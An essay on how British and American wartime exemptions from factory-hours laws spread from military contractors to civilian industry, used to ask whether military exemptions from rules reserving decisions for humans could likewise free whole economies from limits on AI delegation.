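# Wartime suspension of civilian regulation and what it implies for limits on AI delegation

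## How a military exemption could release civilians from a rule

Governments often exempt their armed forces from civilian rules. In peacetime this causes little difficulty, because the armed forces are a small part of the economy. In a major war, factories, railways and laboratories begin to work for the military, and their managers ask for the same exemption. During both world wars, governments relaxed limits on factory hours and other labour protections. Britain did so first for government contracts and later for much civilian work as well. Some of those protections returned before the fighting ended, some afterwards, and some never fully returned.

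Legislators and researchers have proposed rules that reserve certain decisions for humans rather than artificial intelligence (AI), and states generally want their militaries exempt. A military exemption is a clause that places military, defence or national-security uses outside a rule at all times. An emergency clause instead lets a government suspend or relax a rule for civilians during a war or other emergency. Nobody knows whether, in a major conflict, a military exemption from limits on AI would still cover only the military or would expand to free the whole economy from those limits.

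### Limits on AI delegation

A limit on AI delegation is a rule that reserves some decisions or tasks for people, or that requires a person to be able to review and reverse what an AI system does.

If a program scores a family's application for housing assistance and recommends refusal, a limit on delegation would require a caseworker to look at the file and make the decision. New York passed a similar rule in a State Senate bill that barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public benefits without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024, a year before its core provisions were due to take effect. In February 2025 the legislature removed the review requirement, as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reported in a newsletter on state legislation. A later act partly restored the requirement, and the state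 repealed that version in February 2026. Neither version ever bound an agency, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a detailed history from a think tank that opposes the law.

One part of the New York law survived, the ban on transferring public employees' existing duties to an AI system. It now covers nearly every public employer in the state and expires in July 2028. This is also a limit on AI delegation because it reserves tasks for people, but it protects the caseworker's job and does not directly help the family.

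Sometimes human control of a decision depends on an assurance from the agency. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is using AI from 2026 to 2031 to help review requests for certain services. Its administrators have said that licensed clinicians will make the final decisions, according to the American College of Physicians' notice *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025).

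The other kind of limit concerns machinery. Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on a regional electricity grid, opening and closing switches faster than any operator could. A limit on delegation would require that the staff be able to take control of the grid from the system. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, a 2025 Montana bill originally required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. The enacted section, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the operator to develop a risk management policy after deploying the system.

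Security agencies in the United States, Australia and allied countries recommend more than that. Their joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), ends by stressing human decision-making and failsafe mechanisms, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. The guidance is only advice, though, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) found no American instrument specific to AI that settles how to stop a running system.

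New York and Montana each dropped their rule without a war, so when a rule disappears during a war, the war may not be the cause.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Human supervision is expensive, and much of the appeal of an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, is that it can work alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight can undermine that appeal, so a limit on delegation needs a justification. The modest justification is that when someone is refused a benefit, a person should be there who can notice a mistake, and the more ambitious one is the argument from gradual disempowerment.

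*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because the institutions cannot run without human work. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to educate them and give them political rights. Soldiers and clerks can also refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, which is probably the paper's best real-world evidence for its mechanism.

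If AI systems come to do most of this work better and more cheaply, a firm that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to a firm that doesn't. Ministries and armies will face the same pressure from foreign rivals. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and no AI system has to disobey anyone. But with each step the institution needs people less, so the strikes and refusals that might reverse the process become less effective. Companies that profit from automation could also lobby regulators not to slow it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and they think extinction is a plausible result.

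Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this scenario leaves out politics. Its feedback loops all push the same way, and its society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people have often fought over new technologies and changed their course. Which view is right seems to depend mostly on timing. Resistance works while institutions still depend on the people who resist, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to shrink. Opposition might well stop the process if it came early, but later it might have nothing left to withhold. A war could matter a great deal on either view, because it could speed up delegation before any opposition had formed. War is also among the most visible crises, and Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in post-AGI governance*, argues that the habit of putting visible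 crises ahead of slow structural risks is itself a cause of disempowerment.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists the delegation of key decisions to AI as a risk. One anonymous participant guessed that the chance of catastrophe was 10% under business as usual and 5% with pragmatic mitigations, citing gradual disempowerment as a reason.

If the danger is that institutions will stop needing people, the natural reply is to limit delegation by law, so that institutions have to keep some. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, along with restrictions on AI autonomy in particular fields and on AI ownership of assets. They treat these rules mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get round a limit grows with the value it sacrifices, and countries that keep their limits may fall behind countries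 that drop them. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) are less tentative. They say that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and that powerful systems must have an off-switch.

A limit can also remain formally in force after it has stopped serving its purpose. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws this warning from imperial China. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors had palace eunuchs carry military orders because the civil service was too slow. Over time the eunuchs also began deciding which reports reached the emperor first, and their power eventually exceeded the chancellor's, although the emperor kept the formal right to decide. A caseworker who signs refusals drafted by an AI system, based on a file the same system assembled, is in a position similar to the emperor's.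 The caseworker may also lose skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and who may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to make the loss measurable. Their study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a decision procedure by its decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle the outcome when they agree. An observer can track how many people those groups contain, and whether the number falls as AI systems gain decision-making power or start to control which options reach the human members. In the end state of the model, a single smallest coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that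 policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in the deciding groups for high-stakes fields. Their examples include military applications, where governments are least willing to accept an outside rule.

### Why states want military exemptions

The most obvious reason for a military to seek an exemption is speed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent senior Pentagon leaders an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means roughly that a system does what people want of it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same competitive pressure, but Hegseth offers it as a reason to delegate more. The strategy also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements, and Hegseth told staff to weigh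 risks "as if we were at war". The board could not waive a limit on delegation enacted by Congress, so the limit would bind the department unless Congress exempted it. A military that thinks this way has good reason to ask for the exemption while legislators are still drafting the rule.

Governments also dislike letting anyone else decide what their forces may do. Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. Defense One (2026) explains that a use of AI would then need to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher one for machines. A more principled version of this argument is that war already has its own law. States discuss autonomous weapons in a separate forum, under a 1981 UN convention on conventional weapons, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)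 reports a consensus there that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. On this view, soldiers already face limits, and a civilian statute is the wrong place to set them.

Military exemptions also protect secrecy, since an enemy who reads a regulator's inspection report might learn what a military system can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that defence and national-security exemptions recur across the countries in its sample. The rules that apply instead are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist. This makes the principled argument hard to check. It also worsens the problem, raised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), that human control over military systems may decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded authority.

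I think these reasons all have some merit, but they apply much better to a missile battery than to an entire modern defence ministry. Hegseth's strategy gives three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial AI models, brings AI agents into office work, and calls for the newest models within 30 days of their public release. An invoice clerk at the department may soon use much the same system as an invoice clerk at a bank. The bank would notice if a broad military exemption freed the department's clerk from a rule that still applied to its own.

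### Five routes from a narrow exemption to a wide one

A release that begins with the department's clerk could reach the bank's clerk by any of five routes:

- **Redefinition:** legislators, officials or courts stretch the legal scope of the exemption, so that "defence" takes in suppliers and then any work that they consider useful to the country.
- **Permits:** an authority issues more and more official orders that each release a named firm or class of firms from part of the rule for a stated time.
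- **Direction of industry:** the state tells private firms what to produce, for whom and in what order of priority, and shields them from other laws that they break by obeying.
- **Lapsed enforcement:** employers stop complying and inspectors stop insisting, because they believe that the war has suspended a rule which is in fact still in force.
- **Permanence:** the government keeps a temporary release going after the emergency, by renewing it or by writing it into ordinary law.

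Only redefinition widens the military exemption itself. Permits and direction can rest on an emergency clause or on separate wartime powers, so even if legislators drafted a very tight military exemption, most of the economy could still be released from the rule. Enforcement can lapse without any change to the statute.

### How much, for how long, and whether it came back

The legal form of a release is a poor guide to its size. A better test is how much activity the release exempted from the rule, for how long, and whether the rule later applied to that activity again. This test works for both a wartime overtime order and a suspension of human review.

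The size of an exemption is the amount of activity it covers, which a count of legal documents doesn't measure. One order to a whole industry might release more activity from a rule than a thousand permits for small workshops. For factory hours, the relevant measures are the share of workers whose legal limit rose and the number of extra hours their employers could demand. For benefits, the measure is the share of refusals that no person decided, and for electricity, it is the share of supply under systems that nobody could switch off. The exemption swallows the rule when it covers so much activity that the rule no longer constrains most of what legislators wrote it for.

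Duration runs from the day firms stop following the rule to the day they start again. Those dates can differ from those in the order, particularly where enforcement has lapsed.

Whether the activity came back is the hardest part to judge, because a law can return without the practice. Governments sometimes give a restoration pledge, a promise to bring back suspended rules or practices when the war ends, and occasionally they put it in a statute. The ratchet effect, the claim that state powers gained in a crisis shrink afterwards but not to their earlier level, is a reason to doubt such pledges. Delegation to AI adds another difficulty, because people must still be able to do the work. A factory can return to a shorter day as soon as the order lapses, because its workers need no new skills to do so. A benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot restore human review just because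 the law requires it again. Moon and Boudreaux therefore advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, and to maintain the expertise and institutional knowledge this would take.

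## Britain: from government contracts to any work in the national interest

In August 1914 a woman in a British textile factory could legally work up to ten hours a day and 55 hours a week. In other factories the limits were ten and a half hours a day and 60 a week, with a small allowance for overtime. *Economic Effects of the World War upon Women and Children* (Andrews and Hobbs, 1921), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives these figures. The limits applied to women, young persons and children. Adult men had no general legal limit, so when the government relaxed the rules, the change affected women and teenagers.

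Even in peacetime, the law let some trades keep women working late in busy seasons. *The Law Relating to Factories and Workshops* (Bowstead, 1901), a barrister's guide, lists the makers of almanacs, valentines, playing cards and Christmas presents among these trades.

The Factory and Workshop Act 1901 also had an emergency clause, section 150, which let the Home Secretary exempt factories from the Act "in case of any public emergency". The exemption could cover only Crown work, which means work in government factories or under government contracts, and it required an order stating its extent and period. Section 150 was narrower than a standing military exemption, because a government arsenal had to follow the whole Act in peacetime and, in an emergency, any part the Home Secretary had not lifted.

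### Permits for blankets and boot nails

Army suppliers asked for longer hours, night work and Sunday work as soon as the war began. Factory inspectors found this request difficult. German armies were advancing on Paris and British troops needed equipment, but exhausted workers would soon produce less. In September 1914 more than 40% of women workers were also unemployed or on short time, which raised the question of whether it was fair for others to work excessive hours.

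The Home Office began with permits for individual firms, each valid for one month. A typical permit let a firm employ women in eight-hour or twelve-hour shifts at any time of day or night. The firm could instead add two hours on each of five days, which made a 70-hour week. Officials rarely allowed Sunday work or overtime on Saturdays. Later, after conferences with employers and workers, they drew up uniform terms for each trade, though a firm still had to apply before it could use them. Under those terms the working week was about 65 hours in textiles and between 65 and 70 elsewhere, though many employers had asked for far more.

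Between 4 August 1914 and 19 February 1915 the Home Office issued 3,141 overtime permits. The number of exempt factories may have been lower, since a firm that renewed a one-month permit could be counted several times. Few of the permits went as far as the law allowed, and only 54 that authorised night work were still in force at the end of 1914. But the range of trades surprised the inspectors. Besides guns and boot nails, it ran "from blankets to tapes, from motor wagons to cigarettes".

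Nobody had stretched the wording of section 150 to reach a cigarette factory. The army was buying cigarettes, so making them was Crown work.

### The regulation of June 1915

By the spring of 1915 the army was short of munitions, and factories without a government contract, which Section 150 did not cover, were losing men to the army and to firms with contracts. The government could have asked Parliament to amend the 1901 Act, but it was quicker to use the Defence of the Realm Act, an emergency statute of 1914 that let it make regulations for public safety and defence. It added Regulation 6A under that Act on 10 June 1915.

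The text, which The London Gazette (1915) printed five days later, recites section 150 and then extends it. The Home Secretary could now exempt any factory if he was "satisfied" that the exemption was necessary for work "required in the national interest". The need had to come from the loss of men to enlistment or government service, or from "other circumstances arising out of the present war".

This is the redefinition described in the previous section, and it took ten months from the outbreak of war. Under section 150, an inspector could check whether a factory qualified by asking to see the contract. Under Regulation 6A, qualification depended instead on the Home Secretary's opinion. Its wording did not require the work to have a military use, so a firm making shirts for shops could qualify because its men had enlisted, if the Home Secretary thought the country needed the shirts. A firm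 still needed an order that specified an extent and a period.

Saint Lucia has since put both tests into a permanent statute. Its labour law lets a minister exempt workplaces during a public emergency if they do state work or if their activities are "vital to the national interest", so the government would not need a separate measure like Regulation 6A.

Investigators quoted by Andrews and Hobbs said the wider power "proved very difficult to handle properly". By September 1915 the Home Office had special orders for about 27 trades. It then issued a general order for all other non-textile factories legally eligible for exemption, which after June meant almost any factory whose work the Home Secretary considered necessary. The general order allowed seven and a half hours of overtime a week, for a total of 67½ hours, and up to 14 hours in a single day. Munitions firms kept their more permissive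 1914 terms and in special cases could work women for 70 to 80 hours a week.

In 13 months the exemption had grown from single firms with army contracts to most kinds of factory, but the extra hours it allowed were modest. The September order lengthened the legal week by an eighth for an ordinary non-textile factory.

### The belief that the Acts were suspended

Many women worked far longer than any order allowed. In September 1914, when the Home Office had barely begun to issue permits, a false belief spread that the Factory Acts were suspended until the end of the war. The inspectors later admitted that many firms had worked long hours without legal permission. Some employers resisted excessive overtime because they knew from experience that tired workers spoil output. The inspectors thought that these employers resisted it more than the workers did. Women with husbands and brothers at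 the front were often willing to work all day and all night.

The best-documented breach of the law is that of Greenwood and Batley, a Leeds engineering firm that made cartridges. MPs asked about it on 10 June 1915, the day the government made Regulation 6A (Hansard, 1915). John Butcher, the member for York, had heard that the overtime was trifling and that a breakdown of machinery had made it necessary. William Brace, the under-secretary at the Home Office, replied that Butcher was badly misinformed. He said the firm had kept women and young persons at work for 30 hours on end, through Friday, Friday night and Saturday morning. It had then brought them back on Sunday, also illegally, from six in the morning until five in the evening.

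The Home Office prosecuted twice, and the magistrate dismissed the case both times, the second time under the Probation Act. When Butcher pressed Brace on the result, Brace said the department could not help it "if the magistrates make a mistake".

Andrews and Hobbs describe what is almost certainly the same case, without naming the firm. They say the firm already held a permit for moderate overtime. One girl worked for 30 hours and another, who was under 18, worked for 25½ hours before she had an accident, which is how the inspectors found out. The firm's lawyer told the court, "Now is not the time to talk about factory acts," called the prosecution "a piece of fatuous folly" and suggested that the Home Office should have struck a medal for the girls.

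The War Office had agreed to the prosecution. It perhaps had the strongest interest in cartridges of anyone involved, but it still wanted the limit enforced. The pressure to ignore the law came from the firm, its lawyer and a local magistrate. According to Andrews and Hobbs, the magistrate initially dismissed the case on grounds of national necessity. Neither section 150 nor Regulation 6A allowed a magistrate to exempt a factory on those grounds.

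On 5 July an MP asked whether Brace knew that employers and magistrates believed all protective legislation had lapsed. Brace replied that there was a "mistaken impression" in many quarters, and that the Home Secretary had put a notice in that day's newspapers to correct it (Hansard, 1915). A firm could get an exemption only by applying in advance for an order, which covered only specified matters. There were by then "many thousands" of orders, but most allowed no more than seven and a half hours of overtime a week.

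Brace was right about the law, but practice in the factories was considerably worse. Officials from the Ministry of Munitions, the department that ran arms production from 1915, visited the United States in 1917 and admitted that many women had worked nearly 100 hours a week for four to six months after the munitions shortage came to light. An MP cited a factory where girls had worked 95 hours "many times". The longest week allowed by any order that Andrews and Hobbs report was 80 hours, so the last 15 or 20 hours had no legal basis.

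The admission by the Ministry's officials deserves more weight than the factory inspectors' account of 1915, which found little to complain of outside the Midlands. The inspectors were reporting on their own success, while the officials were admitting something that embarrassed them. The admission also fits what the Ministry had learned by the end of 1915, that firms were continually exceeding the maximum and the Home Office could not easily stop them alone.

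In the autumn of 1916, after studies of fatigue, the Home Office narrowed the orders. It confined most of the special hours to munitions work and brought the week back to about 60 hours. It also required that any exemption be "without detriment to the national interest". The phrase "national interest", which had opened the exemption to civilian factories in 1915, was now also a ground for refusing one. By 1917 the remaining emergency orders covered munitions, shipbuilding, boots and various textile industries, along with night work by women in flour mills, oil and cake mills and malting.

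### The same clause in 1939

When Parliament rewrote factory law in 1937, it kept the emergency clause under the same section number. Section 150 of the *Factories Act 1937* allowed exemptions for Crown work in a public emergency and extended these to building and engineering works for the Crown.

The limits were much stricter than in 1914. Women and young persons aged 16 and 17 could work up to 48 hours a week, plus a small annual allowance of overtime, and those under 16 could work up to 44 hours. The 44-hour limit took effect only in July 1939. Later that month, before the war had started, MPs complained that the Home Secretary was already making "very wide use" of a peacetime power to raise it to 48 in particular industries, according to Hansard (1939). They had not expected this when they agreed to the clause.

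Officials had also agreed a procedure in preparation for war, according to Inman's *Labour in the Munitions Industries* (1957), a volume of the government's official history. The procedure let the departments that bought military supplies authorise their contractors to employ women for up to 60 hours a week, if the factory inspectorate confirmed it. Before the end of 1939 the Home Office replaced this with emergency orders for individual factories. These rarely allowed women more than 57 hours, and often allowed 54 or less.

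The only limit on men's hours was a private agreement between the engineering unions and employers, which capped overtime at 30 hours a month. When war broke out, both sides tacitly dropped the cap. They needed no order or official approval to do so.

The wider power came faster this time, through the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939, which Parliament passed just before the war. The Act authorised new Defence Regulations, and Regulation 59 allowed exemptions from factory law beyond Crown work. By November the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, was using it. When an MP, Ellis Smith, asked how many factories, industries and employees were affected, Anderson could not say (Hansard, 1939). Most of the orders rested on section 150, whose scope Regulation 59 enlarged, but it "would often be difficult to determine" how far any particular order went beyond that section.

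In 1915 the government had needed a new regulation to go from covering only Crown work to covering any work in the national interest. Less than three months into the Second World War, the minister who signed the orders said he often could not tell whether a factory was doing Crown work or other work in the national interest.

### Who made the orders, and who could read them

Smith came back on 7 December with three complaints. Smith said factory inspectors were making orders that only the Home Secretary had power to make. The orders had not come before Parliament, so nobody could challenge them there. And officials had told workers' representatives that the Factories Act no longer applied, repeating a rumour from 1914.

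Anderson began his reply, in Hansard (1939), with the rumour. The Act was still in force, and he said it mattered most when factories were busiest, because conditions that harm workers also harm production. By 2 December the Home Office had made orders for about 1,400 factories. It decided each case separately and limited how long each order lasted, and later orders often allowed shorter hours than earlier ones. Anderson preferred this to the general orders of the previous war, at least until employers and unions had more experience of what hours were reasonable.

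Anderson insisted that inspectors had no power to make orders. While a firm waited for a decision, an inspector could tell it that he would not object to certain hours for the time being, but the Home Secretary had to authorise the arrangement afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the official history. Inman reports that a general order made in November 1939 let inspectors authorise up to 57 hours a week in light engineering and metal work without referring the case to the Home Office. Perhaps authorising hours under someone else's order did not, strictly speaking, count as making one. Smith's description was still closer to the truth for a woman who now worked nine hours a week beyond the normal limit.

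The argument about Parliament's role depended on whether the exemptions were "regulations" or "orders". Section 129 of the Act required the Home Secretary to lay regulations before Parliament, which could annul them within 28 sitting days, but it did not require this for orders. Anderson said that the exemptions were orders, which seems correct on the text of the Act. The Speaker had just told the House that they were "in effect Regulations, and not Orders", but had also concluded that no point of procedure arose. Under either reading, MPs did not get a list of the exempt factories. Anderson promised a special report instead.

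Publication would not have been very difficult, since the Minister of Labour published exemptions every month in the 1960s. The London Gazette's *Employment of Women and Young Persons* (1964) lists the factories that received special exemption orders that April, including a photographic processor in Wimbledon and a Royal Air Force maintenance unit.

### From 1,400 factories to 13,000

The case-by-case system broke down in the summer of 1940. Germany defeated France, the British army left the continent without much of its equipment, and for some weeks firms largely ignored the formalities. Men, women and teenagers worked whatever hours they could. The state-owned Royal Ordnance Factories ran ten- or twelve-hour shifts seven days a week, though workers sometimes arranged days off among themselves.

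In June 1940 the government issued a General Emergency Order for all engineering and shipbuilding work. It let women and young persons over 16 work up to 60 hours a week, and those under 16 up to 48. This was the widest legal relaxation of limits on hours so far in the war, but Inman treats it as the start of an attempt to regain control, because many factories had previously observed no limit at all.

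By the end of 1942 more than 13,000 factories were using the general order to work women beyond the normal limits, about nine times as many as had held individual orders in December 1939. Roughly half of them could work women for 55 to 60 hours a week. The statutory 48-hour week still existed, but in the industries that mattered most to the war the exemption had nearly replaced it.

Ministers also gave firms conflicting advice. In July 1940 the Minister of Labour proposed a ceiling of 60 hours a week for men and women, with regular rest days, and other ministers agreed. In January 1941 Lord Beaverbrook, the Minister of Aircraft Production, telegraphed 129 contractors asking for an assurance that work would continue throughout every Sunday. When the Minister of Labour objected, Beaverbrook explained that the telegram was about machines and that giving the workers their days off was the Minister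 of Labour's job, but nobody told the contractors this.

Hours then fell in stages, largely because individual firms learned from experience. By September 1943 the supply departments had accepted limits of 55 hours for men and 50 for women, but they did not specifically instruct their contractors to adopt them. By the Normandy landings in June 1944, average hours were below those limits and well below the 60 that the general order allowed women. In September 1944 the Ministry of Labour proposed a return to 47 hours as soon as possible, and hours moved gradually towards peacetime levels in the last year of the war.

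In both wars the worst excesses followed bad military news: the German advance of 1914, the munitions shortage of 1915 and the defeat of France in 1940. The government also widened the exemption in June 1915 and June 1940, but many firms worked longer hours than any order allowed. The regulations alone do not show those extra hours, or how far practice had recovered by 1944.

### How Crown work grows without new wording

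Regulation 6A and Regulation 59 widened the exemption deliberately. An exemption for Crown work also widens as Crown work increases, even if the rules stay the same, and Inman's employment figures give some idea of how fast.

In June 1940, a little over 2 million people in the munitions industries were working for the three supply departments. In 1943 the figure was about 4 million. If section 150 had been the government's only power, with no Regulation 59, the Home Secretary could have exempted factories for work that occupied about twice as many people in 1943 as in June 1940, without any change to the Act's wording.

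The growth since peacetime must have been larger, because June 1940 was nine months into the war. The totals also leave out the raw materials the Ministry of Supply controlled, such as timber, cotton, wool and fertilisers. But the limits on hours protected only women and young persons, so fewer people lost protection than these figures suggest.

The calculation is the same for military spending as a share of national income. If the armed forces buy a twentieth of what a country produces, an exemption for their suppliers can cover roughly a twentieth of production. If a war raises their share to a half, the exemption can cover half, so anyone who judges it by its peacetime size will badly underestimate it. These figures are illustrative, but Anderson described the process in November 1939, when he told Smith that the number of employees affected was constantly changing, "owing particularly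 to the widespread movement of workers to Government work".

### What the government never suspended

The Factory Acts as a whole stayed in force throughout both wars, partly by choice. Section 150 let the Home Secretary exempt a factory from the entire Act, including the rules on fencing machinery and escaping from fires. But Anderson said in November 1939 that no factory had received such an exemption and that the government did not intend to lift most of the Act's provisions. The orders changed the rules on hours.

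In the First World War even the Ministry of Munitions had to work within the Factory Acts. From 1916 it could give private munitions factories binding directions on women's hours. But the statute, reprinted in the Board of Trade Labour Gazette (1917), provided that these directions did not relieve a factory's occupier of the duty to obey the Acts.

Regulation 59 did eventually relax at least one safety rule slightly. It was still in use 13 years after the war, and Hansard (1958) records that it let the owners of 170 steam boilers wait 18 months between inspections instead of the normal maximum of 14. Another 767 orders exempted particular factories from rules on the employment of women and young persons, and a further 1,665 exemptions concerned evening work. Parliament re-enacted the emergency clause for Crown work again in the *Factories Act 1961*, in almost the same words.

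## The United States and other countries: permits, overtime pay and outright suspension

In Britain one minister could exempt any factory in the country from limits on working hours. No American official could do that, because most American limits were state laws. In both world wars each state decided whether to relax its own limits, and the states took very different approaches. New York refused in 1917 but issued permits on a large scale from 1941. Ohio rewrote its statute for the duration of the war. The federal government mostly left its own hours law unchanged and relied on overtime pay.

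### Time and a half on government work, 1917

Before the First World War, the main federal limit on working hours covered the government's own work. A 1912 law capped the working day at eight hours for labourers and mechanics on many federal contracts. On 4 March 1917, a month before the country entered the war, Congress let the president suspend that limit in a national emergency, provided employers paid at least time and a half for every hour beyond eight. A shipyard with a navy contract could then run a ten-hour day, but it had to pay at least three hours' wages for the last two hours.

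This was nearly the reverse of the British arrangement, in which a factory used its government contract to get out of a limit that applied to factories generally. An American factory came under the federal limit only because it had taken a government contract, so suspending the limit freed no firm that did only civilian work. A firm that took its first war contract in 1917 gained no freedom from the suspension, and if the law covered its contract, it now owed its workers overtime pay.

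### New York refuses and Massachusetts bargains

A state suspension could reach much further, and employers had sought one before the country entered the war. New York's canning firms wanted to work women up to 72 hours a week, and *History of Labor Legislation for Women in Three States* (Beyer, 1932) recounts that Governor Charles Whitman vetoed bills in 1915 and 1916 that would have allowed it. Almost as soon as the United States declared war, State Senator Elon Brown introduced a much broader bill that would have let the state's industrial commission suspend any labour law, under certain conditions, until the war ended.

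Both houses passed the bill by overwhelming majorities. Some legislators thought it unwise but voted for it to avoid being called unpatriotic. Three of the five industrial commissioners also supported it, arguing that they could use the power without damaging the existing laws. At the governor's public hearing, nearly every civic and welfare organisation with an interest in working women and children opposed it.

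Governor Whitman vetoed the bill in June 1917. In his message he cited other countries that had suspended their labour laws and concluded that "we should profit by their mistakes". Brown tried again in 1918 and failed. During the same two years New York extended its hours limits to waitresses in the larger cities and to women who delivered telegrams, so the state ended the war with more protection than it had at the start. Opponents of the hours laws got one small concession, which let women who wrote for newspapers work seven days a week.

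Massachusetts took a middle course. The state's unions feared "wholesale nullification of the laws" and agreed to an act that let employers apply for a suspension if a labour law interfered with emergency war work. A committee made up of the labour commissioner, two representatives of employers and two of wage earners heard the applications. In its first year it received 145 applications and granted 65, mostly for overtime and a few for night work. It then granted fewer, because federal agencies had begun to say that peacetime standards should stay in place.

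Beyer reports that most supporters of labour legislation regretted the committee's existence but agreed that it had done little harm. Their verdict is fairly persuasive because they had opposed any relaxation. But the United States was in the war for only 19 months, and neither state had to maintain its position through a war as long as Britain's.

### Sixteen states in 1943

The Second World War put more pressure on the states. In December 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Secretary of Labor called federal and state officials together to decide how far to relax labour standards while industry converted to war production. The resulting policy recommended an eight-hour day and a 48-hour week. It accepted that some limits might have to be relaxed temporarily, but ruled out any relaxation for children under 16.

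By October 1943 officials disagreed about how well this had worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Laws and Their Administration, 1943* (1945) prints the proceedings of a convention of labour officials in Chicago. The convention's president, Voyta Wrabetz of Wisconsin, said that states had granted modifications only to individual establishments that needed them, and only for limited times. He believed that "the situation is completely under control".

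Mary Anderson, who ran the Women's Bureau, a federal agency for working women, gave the same convention a less reassuring account. During 1943 about 16 states, most of them major industrial states, had passed laws that set aside or raised the maximum hours for women. Seven of them set no daily or weekly maximum in their wartime measures. Anderson agreed that many states had put strict conditions on exceptions. Officials investigated before granting permits, limited them to genuine war work, and sometimes persuaded employers that longer hours would hurt production. But California alone had relaxed its laws for 1,100 firms, about two-thirds of them in 1943.

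Anderson's account is more convincing because, unlike Wrabetz's, it gives figures. Wrabetz may have described the permit states accurately but overlooked the states that had changed the law itself.

*State Labor Laws for Women with Wartime Modifications* (Sullivan and Buchanan, 1945) illustrates the variety of devices in a related set of rules, those on how much women could lift and which jobs they could hold. It describes the rules as they stood in December 1944. The New York and Massachusetts powers in the table also covered hours.

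| State | Who could relax the rule, and how | Main condition | When the relaxation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The governor, by permit | An inspection showed that relaxation was essential to the war effort | With the national emergency |
| Massachusetts | The labour commissioner, by suspending any rule on women's or minors' work | The commissioner thought it necessary | After whatever period the commissioner chose, within the war emergency |
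| New York | The labour commissioner, by permit | A waiver was necessary to speed up war production | When the permit expired |
| Pennsylvania | The labour department, by permission for particular jobs | Minimum ages and safeguards that varied by job | With the war emergency |
| New Mexico | A local school superintendent, by certificate for young women messengers | The work was necessary to the war effort | Six months after the war |
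| Ohio | The legislature, by statute | None for the individual employer | With the war emergency |
| Oregon | The commissioner, by withdrawing the state's order on lifting | None for the individual employer | With the national emergency |
| Utah | The legislature, by statute | Women could work at mines but not underground | On 1 April 1945, or earlier if the governor declared the emergency over |

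Only Utah set a calendar date for the relaxation to end. Most of the others tied it to the end of an emergency, which left open who would declare the emergency over and when.

Ohio's statute reached furthest beyond war production. It cut the list of jobs closed to women from 20 to six, opening jobs such as driving a taxi and working in a shoe-shining parlour, and employers did not have to show any connection with the war.

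Lifting such bans did not hurt every worker. Unions had sometimes promoted them to keep women out of their trades, and Beyer traces New York's 1899 ban on women polishing metal to the men who did that work. A woman who became a taxi driver in Cleveland in 1943 may have been glad the ban was gone. Limits on hours better show whether protection survived, because a longer legal week let employers demand hours that women could otherwise have refused.

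### One firm's permit in New York

New York's permit system began in 1941, when Governor Herbert Lehman authorised the state's industrial commissioner to relax the labour laws for manufacturers, according to the New York State Archives' *War Emergency Dispensation Committee*. The legislature approved the procedure only in January 1942, when it also retroactively validated every decision the commissioner had already made. For some months, then, only the governor's authority had allowed women to work beyond the statutory limits.

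In New York, a parachute factory that wanted to add a night shift, for example, had to apply to the commissioner for a dispensation. The commissioner had to decide whether the waiver was necessary to speed up war production, and also had to consider the workers' health and welfare. A dispensation could suspend the limits on long hours, night work or seven-day weeks, and it lasted six months. A factory that still wanted its night shift after that would have needed a new decision.

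An exemption is usually narrow when it goes to a named firm for a stated reason, expires early and needs approval from an official who can refuse it. The dispensations had these features, but over one 18-month period they covered more than 229,000 women in nearly 2,200 war plants. Most dispensations allowed night work or a week longer than 48 hours.

In 1943, about two years after the first dispensations, the New York legislature extended the system to all essential civilian industries. Britain had taken the same step in June 1915, when it moved from government contracts to work in the national interest. In 1944 Sullivan and Buchanan still described the eligible employers as those engaged in "war work", putting the phrase in quotation marks, though by then it presumably included a good deal of work for civilians.

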